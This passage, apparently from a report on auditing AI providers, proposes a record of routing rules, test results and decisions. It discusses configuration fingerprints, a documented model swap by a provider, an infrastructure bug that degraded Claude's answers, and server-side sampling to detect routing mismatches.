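| Routing | For each request diverted or limited: the rule that triggered, the model that answered and any notice shown |
| Results | The outcome for groups named in advance, and the smallest effect the test could have detected |
| Decision | Whether the company kept, changed or ended the practice, and who approved it |

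The record doesn't need to include message text, though auditors would have to read some messages to judge false alarms. To prevent later rewriting, the company could use a method that Camargo suggests for AI systems in general. The system publishes a signed and dated fingerprint of its configuration, a short code that changes whenever the configuration does. The configuration stays private, but an auditor can check that it matches the fingerprint. Camargo points out that this would prove that the declared software ran, but not that its rules were fair.

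The record would help outside auditors explain the changes they detect. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used probes to detect eight changes, including one in which a service selling access to the model Mistral-7B started to answer differently. The provider, Together AI, reported in its changelog that on January 29 it had redirected requests to a different and larger model, Ministral-3-14B. The first two entries of the record would contain the same information, and the third would show whether the company had redirected everyone. If it had, this was a version update and not an adaptation, which the probes alone couldn't establish. The researchers couldn't explain most of the other seven changes. They suspected that two involved a similar swap at other providers, and a published summary of those providers' records would show whether they were right.

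An auditor reading the record would have missed a fault at Anthropic in 2025. Infrastructure bugs, including a routing error that sent requests to misconfigured servers, degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody had decided to divert these requests, so no rule would have triggered and the routing entry would have been empty.

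To catch such faults, the servers themselves would have to log both the intended configuration and the one actually used for a random sample of all requests. In a sample of 1,000 requests, a routing error that affected 16% of traffic would produce about 160 mismatches, and one that affected 1% would produce about ten. These logs would also expose a configuration change that somebody had deliberately left out of the record, provided that the person couldn't alter the logs too.
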